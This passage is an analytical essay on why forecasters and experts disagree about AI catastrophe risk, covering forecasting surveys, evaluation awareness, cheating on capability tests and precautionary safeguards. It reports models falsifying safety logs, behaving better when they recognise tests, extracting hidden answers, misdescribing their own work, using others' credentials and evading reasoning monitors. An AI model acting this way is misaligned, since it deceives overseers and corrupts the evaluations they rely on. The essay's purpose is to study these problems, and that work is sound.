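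Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The researchers therefore asked participants for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds about 2100 and, in most cases, would be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

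That sounds very small, but even an informative question can do badly on this measure. Someone who follows the rules of probability expects her credence, on average, to end up where it started. If a sceptic at 1% and a worried person at 25% agree on how likely each answer is, they should still expect a gap of at least 24 points after learning the answer. They can expect to move closer only if they disagree about how likely each answer is.

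Suppose the worried person thinks there is a 60% chance that testers will find these capabilities by 2030. She would raise her estimate of the risk to 35% if they did and lower it to 10% if they didn't. The sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that testers will find them, and would move to 3% if they did and 0.5% if they didn't. (I have no data for these numbers and chose them only to be consistent with each person's starting estimate.) If the testers find nothing, the gap between their estimates falls to 9.5 points. If the testers find the capabilities, the gap grows to 32 points, even though the sceptic's estimate has tripled.

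The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned participants' best questions were about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether people they agreed with would change their minds. Following those people could be sensible, since they might have seen new evidence, but it also suggests that some participants form their views in groups.

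### Changing the outcome and the date

The project also shows what happens to a disagreement when the wording changes. The participants answered several questions about the future of AI, with these median forecasts:

| Claim | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| More than 60% of people die within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
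| AI causes extinction, a 50% fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |

The two groups differ by a factor of about 170 on the first claim and only 1.3 on the claim about the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) calls this one of the most thought-provoking results. We can't tell how much of the narrowing comes from the longer period, because the thousand-year question also covers more kinds of disaster. But time clearly matters, since the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

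A sceptic and a concerned participant might therefore both accept that AI could ruin humanity's future and think they agree, but still disagree as sharply as before about whether it could do so by 2100. Their dispute would be substantive by Chalmers's test. It is about how quickly AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

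The sceptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group had in mind the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. This comes close to a disagreement about standards of evidence, but each side accepted some evidence that could count against it. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would move them, and the concerned group would worry less if years went by without any.

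The organisers chose people who strongly disagreed, so less committed people may not be as stubborn. The project also took place in 2023, and the participants have since had three more years of AI progress to think about.

### The 2026 panel

In 2025 the institute started surveying a larger group every month. The first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), attributes about half the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Two experts whose best guesses for the same event are 2045 and 2060 may each think the other's date is quite possible.

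The panel's results from May and June 2026 are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). It asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
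| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two people could agree with every number in this table and still give different forecasts. If Anna thought there was an 80% chance of rapid progress and a 20% chance of slow progress, she would put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 8.4%. If Boris reversed those probabilities, he would say 3.6%. The whole difference would come from their disagreement about how fast AI will progress. But anyone who accepts the table must give a forecast between 2% and 10%, so the much larger gap in the 2023 project must have had other causes too.

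Some of the panel's members expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before 10% of humanity died, while others were less hopeful. Like many of the disagreements on the podcast, this one is about cause and effect.

Superforecasters gave a higher median probability than experts, 70% against 62%, to a smaller harm: an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The general public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters also had nearly the same expectations about when artificial general intelligence will arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups thought it 80% likely that most panelists would agree before 2100 that it exists. Artificial general intelligence here means AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation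 at a reasonable cost. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

Experts and superforecasters have moved closer in their forecasts of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. On a ten-point scale, the ratings of experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and those of superforecasters rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The two groups may still disagree about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, they often made similar short-term forecasts but disagreed about whether AI would kill everyone.

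The definition of a catastrophe matters at least as much as who is forecasting. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* found that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) explains that more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy would each have counted as catastrophic, so a very expensive series of cyberattacks could qualify without killing anyone. The two sets of experts may disagree, but the gap between these figures and the much lower 1% by 2030 doesn't show that they do.

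Even a carefully worded question can leave room for a verbal dispute. The institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute ruled that the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Two people who had argued about whether governments would "restrict dangerous AI" could both have claimed to be right.

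### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Another possible explanation is that people who aren't worried have never heard the case for worrying. Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts gives this some support. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to use some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Field concluded that people trying to communicate AI safety should start by explaining its basic concepts.

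The 2023 project casts doubt on whether this would be enough. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could explain the other side's arguments, but their median forecast rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Most of them were superforecasters rather than AI experts, so Field's respondents might react differently. Some experts who have never considered the arguments may well change their minds when they do.

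Familiarity with a term is also only a rough measure of familiarity with an idea. An engineer who has never heard the phrase "instrumental convergence" can easily realise that a machine can't finish its task after someone turns it off. Field surveyed the 111 respondents only once, and so couldn't establish whether the familiarity or the worry came first.

Most of Field's experts, 78%, agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People who assign very different probabilities to catastrophe can accept that statement, so there is less consensus than the figure suggests. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Field's experts still fell into the two camps described earlier, which see AI as a tool or as an agent. Koçak and colleagues found a similar division among the podcast guests, who differed over whether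 AI is a designed object whose behaviour its makers can anticipate or a process that may escape their control.

### Reasons people give and reasons to believe them

The podcast study and the 2023 project both found that disputes about existential risk are mostly about how AI will develop and what it will cause, much more than about values. Koçak and colleagues cite the journal version of the 2023 project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), as independent support. The agreement is fairly impressive because participants in the 2023 project had weeks to bring out their unstated values, while the podcast study relied on AI models to infer them. METR (2025) describes a similar pattern in a narrower field. Researchers had made some progress in measuring how well AI can do AI research but still disagreed significantly about what the measurements implied, so METR and the institute ran a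 small survey to find where experts differed most.

Both studies depend on the reasons people gave, and people don't always know or admit why they believe something. A guest may call AI harmless because his friends do and think of the jet engine comparison afterwards. The models would extract the same argument from him as from someone the comparison had convinced. They would also extract it whether or not AI will improve gradually, and Koçak and colleagues say they didn't evaluate whether any premise was sound.

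We therefore can't determine from these studies whether LeCun or Yampolskiy has the better-justified view. Field's results don't show this either, since a person can know all the vocabulary of AI safety and still reason badly with it. A median forecast isn't justified just because many experts are close to it.

Scoring people's short-term forecasts can help identify the better judges only where the forecasts differ. In the spring of 2026, the institute's panel predicted how long a software task the best AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert takes. The median was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. All three groups had probably underestimated the pace of progress, but their forecasts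 were so similar that the result gives us almost no reason to trust one group over another about 2100.

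## What if the same test result supports both sides?

A test result can also fail to settle an argument because both sides cite it as support. In one safety test, a model has to record measurements, some of them over a required limit, and the testers check whether it falsifies the log to avoid a penalty. OpenAI's o3 misbehaved in 95.2% of attempts partway through its training, while the released version misbehaved in 0.7%.

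Boris would say that training made the model honest. Anna would say that it may only have learned to behave well when it recognises a test, in which case we learn little from the test about what it does the rest of the time. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), which reports these figures, leaves both possibilities open. At the earlier stage, o3's written reasoning discussed things like graders and monitoring in 54.9% of attempts, compared with 2.7% in the released version. The model may have come to act honestly for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing such reasoning down. OpenAI was still working on ways to tell which had happened.

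### How much good behaviour is worth

As with the negative tests discussed earlier, which side a result supports depends on how likely it would be from a dangerous model and from a harmless one. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. A ratio above 1 means the result is evidence of danger, a ratio below 1 means it is evidence of safety, and a ratio of exactly 1 means it should change nobody's mind.

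Suppose a harmless model behaves well in a certain test 95% of the time. A dangerous one behaves well 30% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, and 95% of the time if it does. Anna and Boris both start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model being tested is dangerous.

| How often a dangerous model recognises the test | Likelihood ratio of good behaviour | Credence after good behaviour | Credence after bad behaviour |
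|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.32 | 7% | 78% |
| Half the time | 0.66 | 14% | 65% |
| Always | 1 | 20% | 20% |

If a dangerous model always recognises the test, it behaves well exactly as often as a harmless one, so good behaviour isn't evidence for either side. Anna's objection then defeats Boris's argument but doesn't support her own side, so her estimate should stay at the 20% she started with.

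If any dangerous model would see through the test and behave just like a harmless one, bad behaviour is uninformative too, because a dangerous model would misbehave no more often than a harmless one. Anna therefore can't assume this and also treat a failure as proof of danger. For failures to support her view, she has to allow that the test catches some dangerous models, and then good behaviour counts at least slightly against her view.

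Treating both results as evidence of danger would be worse still. Suppose Anna says she would move from 20% to 30% if the model behaved well and to 60% if it behaved badly. She would end up at 30% or more either way, so she has no reason to be at 20% now. For any model, the probabilities of the two results add up to 100%, so if a dangerous model is more likely than a harmless one to behave well, it must be less likely to behave badly.

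This applies only when there are two possible results. Anna could consistently worry about a model that lies in half its tests and also about one that never misbehaves in ten thousand, as long as some result in between would reassure her, but she would have to say which result that is.

### How often models recognise a test

The numbers in the table depend on how often models recognise tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. They usually measure it by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study that followed o3 through experimental training meant to improve its abilities, before it had any safety training. During that training, the share of attempts in which o3 identified an alignment test in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. The figure stayed at zero in tests of ability, so o3 hadn't begun to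 mention alignment tests everywhere.

Later models more often mention that they are being tested, which Anthropic calls "verbalized evaluation awareness". Its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more of this than in earlier models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of it than in GPT-6 Astra. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from showing almost none to nearly the American level within a few months.

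For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also used an automated investigator to examine the model's internal activity in each transcript of a behavioural audit. A judge then scored the result from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% isn't comparable with o3's 20.6%, which comes from written reasoning rather than internal activity.

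The two measures can give very different results for the same model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internals anyone can inspect. They could use each model's internal activity to tell test questions from ordinary users' messages better than chance. But when they gave the models questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that it had recognised a test. The internal signal also barely predicted which answers would show such a sign. This may be partly because the signal is crude, since in most of the models it predicted this no better than a direction picked at random. Still, a low rate of written remarks about testing is poor evidence that a model hasn't recognised the test. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's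 2026 risk report says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

### What recognition does to behaviour

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of tests in Indian languages, cites earlier work in which only 5 of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they thought they were observed. During its experimental training, o3 mentioned testing more often as training went on, but in many tests it misbehaved about as often as before or more often.

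If Anna is right, a model that fails to recognise a test should behave worse in it. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity associated with being tested. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model then became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from the business deploying it, with limited effects on other tests. This supports Anna a little. But Anthropic offers another explanation. Asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model spots a suspicious request, and it might ask the same question when dealing with a real criminal.

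*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a larger effect from a less formal experiment, which used a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and tested one line in one kind of task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, anyone who judged Fable 5.2 by its behaviour in obvious tests would overestimate how well it behaves.

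OpenAI has evidence that points the other way. In November 2026, its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test with how they responded in similar situations from real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones, the models' reasoning included a statement that they were being tested.

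The difference seems to come from how the models interpreted the test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it identified the aim as resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. Presumably, ignoring the warning looked like the right answer under the second interpretation. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the test cases and real cases only roughly, and that six models is a small sample.

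So a model that recognises a test can look better or worse than it is. Anna's explanation of good behaviour assumes that a dangerous model would know what the testers wanted. That is likely when the test is whether the model will falsify a safety log, and less likely when the test's aim is obscure. The test scores still helped to rank the models, even though they were wrong about how well each one behaved. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that the models with better scores also tended to do better in real use.

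We can't tell from Anthropic's 43% which of these effects is at work. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company hardly estimates the direction or size of recognition's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. That seems fair. Anna and Boris need to know how often a dangerous model would pass, and they can't work that out from a count of recognised tests alone.

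### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

People sometimes agree about everything a model did in a test but disagree about its score. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from its results on a set of software tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the same measure, but for an 80% success rate. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, the horizon isn't how long the model can keep running.

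The trouble was that Sol cheated, and METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with these attempts:

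| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the situation to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you wear boots. Readings that far apart would make you wonder what is wrong with the scale, instead of what you weigh.

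An invented example shows how the gap can get so large. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if we discard those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. At 40%, the model's 50% time horizon is shorter than these tasks. At 67% or 80%, the horizon is longer, and if these tasks are among the longest available, the estimate is mostly extrapolation. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval.

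Anna and Boris could watch every attempt together, agree on what Sol did, and still disagree about whether it counts as "success". Their dispute would then be about definition, like the one before an ancient court that knows a man stole private property from a temple and has to decide whether that makes him a temple-robber.

If they stop using the word, they will probably find that they want to know different things. Boris may want to know whether Sol can do a month's programming as instructed, in which case a stolen answer is a failure. Anna may be worried about models that get around restrictions, and she would see the theft as evidence of that skill. She still can't cite the 270 hours as a measure of it, because finding a leaked answer to a long task may take very little time.

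They also don't know whether Sol could have completed those tasks honestly. Counting the attempts as failures assumes it couldn't, and counting them as successes assumes it could. Discarding them assumes that Sol would have done about as well on them as on its other tasks of the same length, which is doubtful if it cheated mainly when it was stuck. Testers could find out more by repairing the tasks and running them again. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so testers could vary that too.

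METR reached a view about the risk without a reliable horizon. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It didn't think Sol could fully automate AI research.

There doesn't seem to be a better estimate for Sol. METR says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some releases. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic estimated how fast the company's models were improving, which is different from a time horizon. It put the rate at nearly twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

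Other scores also depend on the rules. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a set of unfamiliar puzzles called ARC-AGI-3 when it used supporting software that isn't open to rival developers, and 62.7% with the standard software. People who quote different scores can both be right because they are answering different questions, and they can end the dispute by saying which software they mean.

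One can also accept METR's rules but doubt that time horizons matter much. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the chart's horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, at an 80% success rate, with figures from inside AI companies. He says AI models reach 80% on real work only for tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The 16-minute figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and part of the gap exists because an expert may do a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR has in mind. But dividing four hours by ten still leaves 24 minutes, which is longer than either company's figure, so the benchmark probably overstates the models' abilities somewhat.

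### Has the debate lost its issue?

These cases look like the reversible questions of ancient rhetoric, in which each side can use the other's argument against it. Boris says the model is safe because it behaved well in a test, and Anna answers that this is just how a dangerous model would behave when tested.

But Anna hasn't really turned his argument around, because she hasn't shown that good behaviour is *more* likely from a dangerous model than from a harmless one. If she shows only that it is equally likely from both, she weakens the evidence against her view but gains none for it, like Pericles when he explains that people collect armour for all sorts of reasons. People who turn arguments around tend to overlook this difference, which the likelihood ratio makes clear.

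Anna says the model recognised the test and would have acted differently if it hadn't. Boris can deny either claim. Both claims are factual, and the experiments on Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2 test the second. The two rich husbands, by contrast, could say nothing about each other that didn't apply equally to themselves.

The two sides agree that the model behaved well, but they now disagree about whether the test was valid, meaning whether behaviour in it is a good guide to behaviour elsewhere. The trial for killing shifted in a similar way, from whether the defendant had a right to kill to whether there had been an ambush. An ancient advocate would have recognised the dispute over validity as an attack on a witness, but his witnesses could lie only about the facts, while here the behaviour that the testers saw may itself have been an act.

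The move can leave them without an answer to the original question. If they agree that a dangerous model would have passed just as easily, they should throw out the result, even if it was their only evidence. They have still made some progress, because Boris has lost an argument he was relying on, and both know that another test of the same sort would be a waste of time.

### Can anything count against a hidden danger?

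Boris has a more serious complaint. When the model misbehaves, Anna says it is dangerous. When it behaves, she says it is hiding the danger. If nobody finds any sign of hiding, she says it hides well. Boris concludes that nothing could refute her, and that she is no longer making a claim about this model.

Boris is right about one version of her claim. If she says that a model might deceive its testers in every test anyone could run, no test result can count for or against her claim. The claim also applies equally to every model, so it gives her no reason to worry more about the new model than about the old one.

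Anna can make a narrower claim, for instance that the model behaves worse when it doesn't recognise a test. If so, it should behave worse in real use than in testing. Hsu and Arnesen looked for this and found the reverse in all six models, which is evidence against the claim for those models and that kind of behaviour. For Fable 5.2, the effect of the added line was what Anna would expect. The claim is falsifiable, since evidence has gone against it in one case and supported it in another.

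Boris can make the same mistake in reverse if he dismisses every failure by saying that the situation was contrived and the model could tell. Hsu and Arnesen's results make that explanation more plausible, but if he always uses it, no test could convince him that a model was dangerous.

Poor scores on tests of dangerous abilities lead to the same argument. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests, and Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that it recognised the tests and held back. The obvious alternative is that it isn't any better at biology. Mowshowitz bases his suspicion on a discrepancy between these scores and Sequitur Research's own evaluation, which found large improvements, so he isn't just counting every result as a sign of danger. But differences between the tasks might also explain the discrepancy. To find out, someone would have to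 give the model equally difficult tasks, some of which look more like tests than others, and see whether its scores differ.

The best answer to Boris is to collect kinds of evidence that would go wrong for different reasons. OpenAI says it combines three: fixed tests, observation of models during training and real work, and auditor agents, which are AI systems that keep changing a situation in search of misbehaviour. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task and fabricating records to replace lost ones. Peralice found a similar problem by comparing Fable 5.2's account of its work with its code, which showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. Before that comparison, the model had seemed almost unbelievably honest, and peralice had taken the few reported violations for errors by the automatic grader.

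Suppose each of three methods would catch a dangerous model half the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. If their errors are independent and none of them finds anything, a 20% credence that the model is dangerous should fall to about 3.5%. If they always make the same errors, the three together provide no more evidence than one, and the credence should fall only to about 12%. Anna and Boris can therefore agree on every result and still disagree about how much the methods' weaknesses overlap.

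Different checks on a model often share a weakness. OpenAI replays real conversations to make its tests more realistic, but warns that inconsistencies in the simulated parts can still reveal that the situation is artificial. Reading a model's reasoning is a separate check only while the reasoning is informative, and OpenAI's card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evades this monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Evidence from outside the test scores is harder to dismiss. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity testing.

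METR's report on Sol is close to what Boris complains about. Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and METR found this somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported these faults, which suggests that it would notice worse ones. METR added that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. Boris may reasonably ask what a developer should do if fixing its model makes the evaluators more suspicious.

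METR's position is coherent, though, because it doesn't count every result as bad news. Anyone reassured by visible faults has to be less reassured when they disappear, at least until she knows why. It would be a good sign if OpenAI's records showed that the faults went away after it removed the rewards for cheating, but a bad sign if they went away after it began penalising models for reasoning about cheating. METR says nobody can check this in an ordinary pre-release test, because it requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

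## What happens when a decision cannot wait for the evidence?

A company with a finished model can seldom wait for an outside check that would explain why the model's faults disappeared. Clara can suspend judgment until there is a better trial, but the company, like Laksha with her patient, has to decide before then. If it withholds the model, nobody can misuse it, but biologists and everyone else have to do without it. If it releases the model, people may misuse it before the better trial is finished.

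To choose, the company has to compare the likely harm with the cost of preventing it.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

Suppose a filter would completely prevent novices from getting dangerous help, and would cost $10 million in blocked research and lost customers. If the model is dangerous and the company releases it without the filter, the average loss is $200 million. (This average allows for the possibility that nobody misuses the model. A 1% chance of a $20 billion outbreak would produce it.) The company should adopt the filter if:

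probability that the model is dangerous > cost of the safeguard / loss it prevents

The filter is worth its $10 million if the chance of a $200 million loss is above 5% (10/200). After the negative test whose sensitivity they disputed, Anna put that chance at 15.6% and Boris put it at 2.6%. Without the filter, Anna expects a loss of $31.2 million and Boris expects one of $5.2 million, so only Anna thinks the filter is worth buying.

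| Loss as a multiple of the safeguard's cost | Cut-off | Anna (15.6%) | Boris (2.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | No filter | No filter |
| 20 | 5% | Filter | No filter |
| 100 | 1% | Filter | Filter |

Their disagreement about the model is the same in every row, but they would act differently only in the middle one. If the loss is 100 times the cost, Boris wants the filter even though he thinks the model is probably harmless.

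They could also agree about the model and disagree about the filter. Suppose both put the probability at 10%, but Anna thinks the loss would be 50 times as bad as the filter's drawbacks, and Boris, who is tired of having his harmless questions blocked, thinks it would be only 5 times as bad. Their cut-offs are then 2% and 20%. Another trial with novices probably wouldn't help them much. They would do better to find out how much legitimate research the filter blocks.

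Real filters don't stop everything. If this one prevented only half the loss, the cut-off would double to 10%. If it prevented 30%, the cut-off would be nearly 17%, and even Anna would do without the filter. A filter also prevents less if attackers can easily switch to another tool. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international review of AI risks, reports that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards, although a novice may not be able to use such specialised tools.

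The company can also withhold the model. Suppose the loss from a dangerous model rises to $2 billion. Withholding the model would cost $100 million and prevent all the harm, while a filter would cost $10 million and prevent 80% of it. The company should then release the model without a filter if its credence that the model is dangerous is below about 0.6%, release it with the filter if its credence is between 0.6% and 22.5%, and withhold it if its credence is higher. Anna and Boris would both choose the filter. So would Clara, even if all she could say was that the probability was between 2% and 20%.

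### When developers could not rule out a danger

Several times since 2025, developers have applied stronger safeguards because they couldn't rule out a danger. They published some of their evidence, but no probability or cut-off.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company's policy required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required them for any model that Anthropic had not yet found to be far enough below that threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had judged an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below. Opus 4 did clearly better on some weapons-related test tasks, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently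 from anything they had tested before.

Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but its policy already required the added protections unless it could show that the model was safely below. The company added separate language models that monitor what users ask and what Opus 4 answers, and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. It also offered rewards to people who found ways around these filters. To stop thieves from copying the model and running it without filters, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls. It warned that the filters would sometimes block legitimate requests, and said it might remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

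Anthropic had been able to rule out the danger for one model and couldn't for the next, which is some evidence that the second was more dangerous. This makes "we cannot rule it out" a stronger reason than it sounds, given how little people can rule out. Anthropic also didn't say it about every new model, since it judged that Claude Sonnet 4, which also improved on Sonnet 3.7, did not approach the threshold.

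OpenAI had more mixed results when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology two months later. It reported that the model did no better than earlier ones on 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, although all the models beat the human average of 40%. On ten very hard questions from SecureBio that depended on searching the scientific literature, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that didn't refuse dangerous requests. They found that it might compress days of research into minutes, but that its mistakes could set a partly experienced person back by months.

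OpenAI assumed that enough small improvements could together take a model across the threshold. This seems sensible when a threshold is vague, because there may never be a single result that shows a model has started to "meaningfully help" a novice. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. These included training it to refuse suspicious requests and flagging others for experts to review. OpenAI gave the same reason, in nearly the same words, for its next major model, gpt-5-thinking.

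An outside critic complained in *ChatGPT Agent* that OpenAI didn't say whether it had also put in place the security controls required at its High level, and that outsiders couldn't have checked such a claim. Both points matter because the case for a precaution depends on how much harm it prevents.

In August 2026 OpenAI took precautions at an earlier stage. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if, given only a goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems. OpenAI had come to this view the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security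 rules, and monitored Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model worked as an agent.

By 1 September OpenAI had reached a firmer conclusion, that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In other assessments, it broke out of a browser's protections and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary account.

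According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released Astra two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Someone who is certain that a model is dangerous has to be very confident in the safeguards to release it. In the example with a $2 billion loss, the safeguards would have to prevent at least 95.5% of the loss for release to be better than withholding. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. We can't use that figure as the share of harm prevented, because other safeguards may catch what the model doesn't refuse, and not every request that gets through leads to an attack. Once OpenAI had established what Astra could do, opponents of the release had to argue mainly about the safeguards.

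OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding about hacking. A year after the release of ChatGPT agent, the company was still only "treating" its models as High in biology. Testers can have a model attack real software in an isolated environment and see whether the attack works, but they can't ask novices to make a dangerous virus.

### Precautions can do harm too

The precautionary principle, well established in European environmental law, holds that officials must not postpone action solely because scientists are uncertain how large or likely a risk is. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), an article about the legal status of AI systems, gives three conditions for applying it. There must be scientific uncertainty about the harm, the harm must be serious or irreversible, and doing nothing must carry a greater risk than taking proportionate precautions.

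The third condition requires much the same comparison as the cut-off rule, so anyone applying the principle still has to make it. The principle does rule out the argument that we should do nothing because nobody has proved the danger. Boris would have to give up that argument, but he could still oppose the filter because he thinks the danger is too unlikely to justify the cost.

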